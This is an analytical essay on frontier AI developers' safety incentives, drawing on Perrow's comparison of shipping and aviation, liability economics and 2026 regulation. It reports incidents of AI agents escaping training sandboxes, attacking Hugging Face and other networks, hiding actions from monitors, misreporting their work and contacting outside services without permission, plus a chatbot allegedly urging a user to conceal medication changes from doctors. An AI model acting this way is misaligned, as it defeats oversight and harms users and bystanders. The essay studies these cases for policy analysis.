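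That continuing expense is better evidence of restraint than the two-week stop. Any company might stop work after attacking a stranger's network, when journalists and senators are asking questions. It is harder for a developer to keep paying for the monitor a year later, when a rival has chosen a cheaper one.

The September pause also led to a lasting restriction on training. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its training environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models offline. The models practise on stored web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

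OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this when they published on 22 October.

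### The cost of waiting

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to a real test than either training pause because it was a product with a launch date. It wrote better than earlier models and needed less help with long tasks. But it more often misreported what it had done, and it started work or contacted outside services without permission, according to the Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua reports in *OpenAI скасувала оновлення для моделі Astra через проблеми з безпекою* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, where people expected to see the model.

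OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. OpenAI can also reuse the base model, so most of the investment still has value. The case shows that a failed alignment test can stop a launch, but not what OpenAI would do if a model behaved well towards customers but endangered other people.

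Anthropic's delay is unusual in that no incident prompted it. Amodei explained that the company wanted better alignment and security for its model weights, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

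Tech Trenches doubts the training run's schedule, which is easy to doubt because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. A sceptic could add that the run might have been late anyway, for lack of chips or finished code.

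The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing provides some corroboration. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. It listed this among the risks and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, the blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

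Public shareholders give Anthropic a new reason to hurry, but they have not yet punished it for waiting. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. That is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. A clearer test would be a quarter in which Anthropic lost customers to a rival's newer model and still waited.

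### Whether safer models get riskier work

Perrow also tested an industry's incentives by looking at how it used safety devices. He thought these devices often let the people in charge run a system faster or in worse weather. A shipowner who buys radar can use it to avoid collisions at the old speed or to keep sailing through fog. If owners always choose to sail through fog, they carry more cargo but have about as many wrecks.

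*The Human Element in Shipping Casualties as a Process of Risk Homeostasis* (Vinagre-Ríos and Iglesias-Baniela, 2013) argues that shipping accidents reflect risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they are willing to accept. From 1994 to 2011, serious accidents and total losses among ships over 500 tons fluctuated around 1.32 percent of the world fleet per year, with no downward trend. Meanwhile, owners used automation and better navigation equipment to justify smaller crews. The paper cites research in which one in four seafarers had fallen asleep on watch and almost half worked more than 85 hours a week.

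The researchers also compared accidents with profits. They had no direct measure of profit, so they used orders for new ships, which rise when owners expect good business. Over the 18 years, the correlation between orders and serious accidents was 0.865. Squaring this gives 0.748, so orders statistically accounted for about 75 percent of the year-to-year variation in accidents.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation uses the number of accidents, not the rate, and the fleet was growing. More ships would have more accidents even if captains were as careful as before. The rate did fall after the Asian crisis of 1997 and the financial crisis of 2008, but ships may have been less busy then. The paper also cites reports that owners neglect maintenance in bad years, so danger does not come only with high profits. The flat accident rate supports Perrow better than the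 correlation does.

Frontier developers use some of their safety gains to increase production. OpenAI presented Astra's better behaviour as a reason for customers to delegate work with more confidence. After the company restored access to the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox, it adjusted the new controls to interrupt the model less often, according to IT Brief UK. It also plans to make Astra's safeguards interrupt less often and to widen access.

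OpenAI earns more when customers let its agents run longer without supervision. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model writes for software customers. An agent that works all night writes far more tokens than one that stops every ten minutes for approval.

GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws, shows how wider use could offset a safety improvement. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it left its permitted bounds in under 1 percent of cases, compared with about 5 percent for the previous version, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November, and planned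 to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its most advanced security programme. If the same rates held in ordinary use, five times as many tasks would produce about as many breaches as before. Each breach could also do more damage, because the new model is better at hacking.

Growth alone does not make an industry error-inducing. Airlines also used safer aircraft to fly many more people, but accidents per flight fell so far that total deaths fell too. The equivalent measure for AI would be serious incidents per hour of unsupervised work, considered alongside the total number of incidents. No developer publishes those hours, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

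Some of OpenAI's recent choices go against Perrow's prediction. OpenAI could have used its improved monitoring to give models in training freer access to the internet, but it took them offline. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although the model was better at working alone. In a safety policy published on 18 November, it kept its requirement for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and acknowledged that this slows releases. The homeostasis argument fits what OpenAI does with finished models better than what it does in its laboratories.

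### A few large owners

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and this concentration could make the industry easier to keep safe than shipping, which has thousands of owners, many of them small. A regulator can learn how each AI developer works, which it could never do for every shipowner. Some shipowners put each ship in a separate company, which leaves an injured party with little to claim beyond the ship and its insurance, whereas the largest AI developers have assets worth suing for. Fewer companies also have to agree on a common precaution, and each can watch whether the others keep to it.

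Concentration may also make the race worse. One shipowner who keeps a vessel in port hardly affects the rest of the trade, but a frontier developer that stops for six weeks may give a rival the lead. That fear is behind Anthropic's revised policy. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large aircraft, and competition with Airbus still pushed Boeing into the 737 MAX, so having few manufacturers is not enough to make them cautious.

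Failures can also spread through the few suppliers the developers share. Irregular tested models for several of the largest companies, and its mistakes exposed outsiders to more than one developer's agents. Information is also concentrated. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine because only OpenAI had the records. A company this large can also have more political influence over its regulators than a small shipowner can.

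### Who could stop a release

On paper, two of the leading developers have owners or directors with duties beyond profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, and the foundation's board has a safety committee with the authority to delay a release. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and have the power to choose a majority of its directors. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

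Individuals have more control at the other American developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through special shares. A founder with that much control can ignore investors who want a faster launch or employees who want a slower one, and nobody can remove him for it.

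No board or trust is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model. Executives announced and explained the pauses of 2026. A board may have pressed the executives in private, but the public cannot tell whether a board agreed with every decision or never examined the decisions at all. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had already found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal safety advisers.

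The one board that openly used its power over a leading developer soon lost that power. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him resigned. The dispute was not over a particular release, and the directors explained their decision badly. Many employees trusted Altman, but they also had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal put a pending sale of their shares at risk.

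Anthropic's trust has faced no comparable test in public. If directors chosen by the trust blocked a profitable release now, they would have to justify the loss to outside shareholders. Those shareholders would have a weaker complaint than Microsoft had in 2023, because Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety might reduce its revenue.

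## Who is harmed and who pays

Anthropic warned shareholders in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue. Accidents could also cost shareholders money, but only to the extent that the company has to pay for the damage. If other people bear most of the damage, a precaution that benefits the world overall can still lose shareholders money.

Perrow's contrast between ships and aircraft depends partly on who the victims are. Influential people fly and can demand safety, and any passenger can switch airlines. Shipping accidents mostly harm sailors and coastal residents, and the residents buy nothing from the shipowner. After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, the tanker's owner asked an American court to limit its liability to the value of what remained of the ship, a single lifeboat worth $50. The British and French governments eventually settled for £3 million, but Britain first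 had to serve its writ on a sister ship in Singapore, which a Cornish hotelier could not have done.

### Four groups of victims

AI models sometimes harm their own developers, as when OpenAI's agents took over one of its internal services in July 2026. OpenAI bore the whole loss, but this did not make it very cautious, since it resumed its hacking tests two days later.

Paying customers lose money or reputation, as Deloitte did in 2025 over the invented references in its report to the Australian government.

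The most serious claims of harm to users concern deaths. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off her medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model she used. Some of the users who died were minors. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Habib died by suicide in April. His parents say he had raised the subject with ChatGPT 23 days earlier and that nobody alerted them. No court has ruled on either family's claims.

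Hugging Face is the best-documented third-party victim, but the most serious allegations concern violence. In August 2025, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that a lawsuit claims ChatGPT worsened his mental illness.

### Closer to aviation or to shipping

Executives and officials use chatbots, but they can rely on them every day without experiencing their worst failures. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many influential people are presumably among them. When they fly, they share the risk of a crash with everyone else on board, but each chatbot conversation is separate, so a model can harm one user without affecting another. An executive who can call a doctor may use a model for years without trouble, while the same model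 harms an isolated teenager.

Some victims do have influence. Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI within weeks of learning that an agent had broken into a Medicare portal. Teenagers can't vote, but their parents can, and a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. A job applicant whom a model wrongly ranks last has no comparable ally. For now, AI looks more like aviation when a failure alarms governments or parents, and more like shipping when the losses are hidden or spread thinly across many people.

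The victims of a very large AI accident would probably be bystanders, as in shipping, even though so many people use AI. If an agent damaged a power grid, a ChatGPT user left without electricity would be a bystander, and cancelling a subscription would not have prevented the accident.

### What a company gains from precaution

Economists have a simple model of how much a company will spend to prevent accidents. It chooses its level of precaution, x, to minimise

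c(x) + s·p(x)·H

Here c(x) is the cost of the precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident, H is the harm it would do, and s is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for. A company that follows this rule adds precautions until the last dollar it spends reduces its own expected losses by one dollar. The best level of precaution for society is the one the company would choose if s were 1, because it would then expect to pay for all the harm.

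Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls from $1 billion to $500 million a year, a saving of $500 million, which is well above the cost. But a company that bears only 20 percent of the harm (s = 0.2) gains just $100 million, so it declines. It would adopt the measure only if s were above 0.4, which is the cost divided by the saving (200 ÷ 500).

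In the model, the company knows the odds, but no frontier developer has published such an estimate. If its managers believed the yearly chance was only 0.01 percent, they would calculate that halving it saves $5 million in expectation, and they would reject the measure even if they expected to pay for all the harm. Underestimating the chance can thus have the same effect as a low s, and making the company pay more will not correct the estimate.

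Nobody has measured s for a frontier developer. Its value depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the company, whether they win, and how much of their loss they recover. If half of the victims could trace the harm, half of those won, and the winners recovered 80 percent of their losses, s would be 0.2 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). A higher s is not always better. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that relying on liability alone could make companies too cautious with a new technology. A developer that paid for every harm but received only part of the benefit might hold back a useful model.

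### What developers have paid so far

No jury appears to have awarded damages against a frontier developer for a death or injury. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's death and argue that its app was a defective product. In January 2026, the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

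Most of the other suits are at an early stage. They usually combine claims of product liability (the product was defective) and negligence (its maker was careless). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, alleges that ChatGPT is a defective product and names Sam Altman personally. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from states. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on how the company tests autonomous agents, which could matter to people who have never used ChatGPT.

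OpenAI is contesting these claims. It blamed the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine on his "misuse" of ChatGPT. In September, it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November, the province was still arguing that its own case belonged in California, where OpenAI keeps its records (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

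In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, the largest known payment by a frontier developer. News publishers are also suing OpenAI, and Ontario's Court of Appeal has allowed a suit by Canada's largest news organisations to proceed, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026).

Wan's parents use this difference in their argument. OpenAI's published rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI could have made the medical rule just as firm. The economic model predicts this difference in firmness if a company expects to pay publishers more reliably than patients. But OpenAI could also have an innocent reason, since few people need a chatbot to recite a novel, whereas a flat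 ban on discussing medicines would deprive many users of good information.

Meta's cases over harm to children give some idea of what OpenAI might eventually owe. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in 2026. In New Mexico, a judge added more than $500 million to the jury's $375 million and ordered changes to Meta's products (Los Angeles Times, *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence*, 2026). Meta was appealing both verdicts when the states' federal case went to trial in August. That month it settled with nearly every state for $18 billion (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

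Meta claimed before the trial that the states wanted more than $1 trillion, so it paid less than 2 percent of that. Neither number measures the harm, so we can't work out s from them. The settlement came almost five years after Frances Haugen's testimony, and a manager deciding on a launch may not care much about a payment that far away.

A court order can cost a company more than damages. The eight states suing OpenAI want it barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A court may well refuse, but a company trying to automate its own research would have reason to spend money to avoid even a small chance of such an order.

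### Contracts and limited assets

Developers can reduce s by contract. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous year. A court may refuse to enforce such a limit after a death, and it cannot bind someone who never accepted the terms. The limit is more effective against a customer with an ordinary financial loss.

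*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells the same AI system to several competing companies, which bear the cost of the system's accidents. The developer still has some reason to make the system safer, because customers will pay more for a safer one. But it decides how much to spend on safety before negotiating the price, so the price may not reflect the full value of the added safety. Suppose extra training would cost the developer $10 million and save its customers $15 million. If the developer could charge them for only half of that saving, it would recover only $7.5 million, so it would skip the training.

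Tsoy finds a similar outcome when the developer is liable, presumably because the price adjusts. So whether the victim can make either company pay may matter more than which one the law holds responsible. The model includes only the companies' own losses, such as penalties and lost reputation, and leaves out catastrophes.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call an injurer "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to cover the harm it does. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company ignores any liability beyond its assets. A developer with $20 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so its s would be at most 0.2 in a $100 billion accident and 0.02 in a $1 trillion one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the problem also affects large firms and cites strong evidence of it from environmental liability.

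The biggest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, but much of that value reflects expected future profits and could disappear after a disaster, just when victims needed compensation. In the worst case, human extinction, no one would be left to compensate.

### The difficulty of proof

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reveal too little about their safety work for courts to assign blame. Its example is medicine, where a patient's family may be unable to tell whether the doctor was careless or the AI system malfunctioned. The paper predicts that the problem will be far worse for models that act on their own. That does not quite follow, because when an agent acts alone, there is no doctor to share the blame, and the developer may have a full log of what the agent did. The family's main difficulty would then be getting the log.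 A proposed EU directive would have given claimants a right to such evidence for high-risk systems, but the EU abandoned the proposal in 2025.

American negligence law is demanding in principle. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver aboard, though tugs commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that rejected the $200 million measure in the example would be negligent and could owe the full $100 billion. If victims could always prove such a case, and the developer could pay the damages, it would adopt the measure. Kierans and colleagues add that courts could treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. These standards include federal guidance that developers should have a plan for halting work on a system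 that proves too dangerous.

English law may be more lenient. Under the *Bolam* rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their colleagues accepts, provided the practice has a logical basis. This could protect a developer whose rivals all skip the same test. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent's harmful act may have been hard to foresee, and that a developer might blame a user who broke the model's safeguards.

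Claimants may also struggle to prove what happened. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Gates faces a lower standard of proof in civil court, but he has to show both what his wife did and what the chatbot contributed.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues the opposite, that a developer's position is weaker than the tugboat operator's. The operator had failed to obtain the means of learning about the danger, whereas a developer may already have warnings in its own logs and risk assessments. The argument is persuasive for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has published its earlier warnings. It also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to discourage keeping such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, fear of liability has led companies to bury the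 findings of investigations. Heavier liability could therefore raise s but leave the industry knowing less about its mistakes, unless the law also required disclosure. Some reformers would avoid part of this problem by making developers liable without proof of carelessness.

### What reputation adds

Developers can reply that they fear more than the courts, because an accident can drive away customers, scare investors and provoke new laws long before a verdict. In the worked example, a company that expects to pay $20 billion in court would need to expect another $20 billion in lost value for the measure to break even. That is just 2 percent of the value of a company worth $1 trillion. If investors reacted that strongly, concern for its reputation could give the company much of the incentive that the courts do not.

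OpenAI has particular reason to worry about investors. It was preparing its first public sale of shares when several states subpoenaed it over user safety in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies with chatbots changed their policies before any court order, to prepare for possible investigations.

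There is less evidence that customers punish developers. According to the states' complaints, ChatGPT had nearly half of the American market more than a year after the Raine family's suit made headlines. Its share might have been higher without the publicity, but users have not deserted it. Investors may also blame the whole industry for one company's accident, which would spread the loss to rivals and give the careless company less reason to prevent accidents. Harm damages a company's reputation only if people hear about it, which gives the company another reason to keep quiet.

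A company that does have to pay has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs. Levy reports that after its settlement, Meta quickly urged other companies to adopt similar protections for children. OpenAI answered the eight states by calling for policies that cover the entire industry. Both companies may also sincerely want safer products.

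## How strong regulators are and whether developers can avoid them

OpenAI and Meta can call for rules that bind the whole industry, but an authority has to enforce them. That authority can restrain a developer only if it can see what happens inside the company and can stop a release or punish a breach, and only if the company expects it to use those powers. Even a strict authority achieves little if developers can escape its jurisdiction, as shipowners do by registering their ships abroad.

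No authority appears to have fined a developer under a law written for frontier models.

| Authority | Access to information | Power to stop a release | Penalties | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, questions, tests of the model | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Two rounds of questions |
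| California (SB 53) | Risk summaries, incident reports | None | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Risk summaries, incident reports | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas | None in advance | Orders, and fines mainly for breaking them | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
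| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to share | None | None | Tests models by agreement |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Assessments before launch | Can refuse to register a public service | Warnings, fines, suspension | Hundreds of registered services |
| White House Accord | Audits for each company's own board | None | None | Six companies signed in September |

### The European Commission

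The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier developers of any regulator outside China. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines.

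EU fines are large enough to affect a developer's decisions. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion is considering a precaution that costs $200 million a year. The maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so the precaution would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that fine by more than about 13 percentage points (200 ÷ 1,500). New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million. Even if a fine were certain, it would equal only 1.5 percent of the precaution's yearly cost, although the state could fine the company for several violations.

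So far the Commission has only requested information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model, so it no longer has to rely on what developers report about themselves.

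On 6 November, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirms that the companies had reported incidents, but says the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

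Virkkunen said investigations could follow. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is weak. France's data protection authority took eight months to impose its first large fine under the EU's privacy law, on Google in January 2019.

More seriously, the AI Act may not cover these incidents at all, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think it does not apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, arguing that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this argument. If courts reject it, the Commission will have little power over pre-sale research and testing, when the worst known incidents of 2026 happened.

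### American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report the most serious incidents and summarise the risks from models they use internally. The state cannot block a release, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

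Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the California attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, in breach of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Such a law can cover conduct that SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may miss, but a court applies it only after the event. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), defendants in California have also been unable to argue since January that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

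California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 that would add outside checks. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in court. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet standards of conduct. As introduced, neither bill would let the state stop a model's release.

New York is preparing to supervise developers more closely. On 10 November, it opened a registration portal for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Every three months, these companies will have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A new university research centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review safety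 frameworks. This could give officials the expertise to challenge developers' claims, but it is unclear whether developers will let the centre test unreleased models.

New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But a state spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

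Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and adds independent audits from 2028. The audits assess compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass simply by following it. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws should make developers easier to observe, but they leave companies to decide whether to release a model.

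### Washington

No federal agency appears to have general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A bipartisan bill introduced after the Hugging Face attack would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. For now, the government examines unreleased models under a voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June.

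The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel companies to hand over evidence. In October, it demanded evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. The investigation had produced no public finding by early December.

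Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors then reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Executives at several developers can overrule their safety staff, so a committee that did this well would add an authority those companies lack.

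Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show what such a short text promised. The directors would also be enforcing the accord against the company that appointed them.

Federal policy may still become stricter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force that is considering mandatory incident reports and must report to the president within 120 days. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and he cites a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports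 that Democrats have criticized the task force, saying it cannot replace enforceable safeguards.

### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise and tests models before release, but only with the developer's consent, and it cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds.

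Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. However, the assessment focuses on political and other prohibited content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not have stopped an internal evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator that can block a launch may still do little for safety if it mainly checks for other kinds of error.

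### How shipowners choose a regulator

The *Torrey Canyon* flew the Liberian flag, but a company in Bermuda owned it, an American oil company had chartered it and its crew was Italian. Every ship must be registered in a country, known as its flag state, which is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board wherever the ship sails. Many countries register only ships with a real connection to them, but open registries, such as those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, accept owners from almost anywhere. They compete for registration fees by offering low taxes and freedom to hire cheaper foreign crews.

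An owner can therefore choose the country that will regulate the ship, and switch flags if the registry becomes too demanding. A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a country the owner has little connection to, often for lower costs or lighter rules. The flag state earns money from each ship and loses that income if the owner leaves. The ship may never sail near the flag state's coast, so the state loses little if the ship has an accident. Flag states usually leave inspections to classification societies, which the shipowners pay.

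Countries harmed by the resulting accidents responded by inspecting ships in their own ports. In 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, another Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled over 220,000 tons of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships. Their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban one that repeatedly fails inspection.

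Inspectors also publish each flag's record and pay more attention to ships from flags with the worst records. Ships with a bad flag now lose time in port, which gives registries a reason to improve. For years, Liberia has been on the memorandum's "white list" of flags with good records.

Port inspection works partly because almost every maritime country has accepted the same basic safety treaties, so an inspector in Rotterdam can check a ship under any flag against rules its owner already knows. But the inspector has no power over a ship that only passes by. The tanker *Prestige* was on its way to Asia in 2002 when it sank off Spain with a cargo of heavy fuel oil.

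### What a developer can move

A developer would avoid few of the new safety rules by incorporating elsewhere, though doing so is easy. Elon Musk, for example, incorporated xAI in Nevada while it operated from California. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. According to the National Law Review, the location of the company's headquarters does not by itself decide whether the law applies. The European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market.

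Developers have occasionally talked about leaving a regulator's jurisdiction. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and when California's attorney general accepted the restructuring that October, he said the company had committed to stay. That dispute was more about the nonprofit's assets and control than about rules for AI models.

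Developers can move training to wherever there is enough computing power. OpenAI and several partners are building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and xAI has announced one in Saudi Arabia. The companies cite energy, investment and demand for local computing. Weaker safety rules could also attract them, but no public evidence shows that a developer chose a site for that reason.

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to operate so as to fall under weaker rules. The clearest case in AI concerns chips. US export controls prevent Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips, so some rented access to them in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to address this loophole on 16 November. A week later, the department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore,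 and six others in Southeast Asia to its trade blacklist.

This case suggests that developers will use computers abroad when a rule at home burdens them enough. It also suggests that the United States could still restrict them there, because they all depend on a few chip suppliers that it can regulate. That power depends on enforcement. Commerce officials had investigated Megaspeed for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department followed proper procedure.

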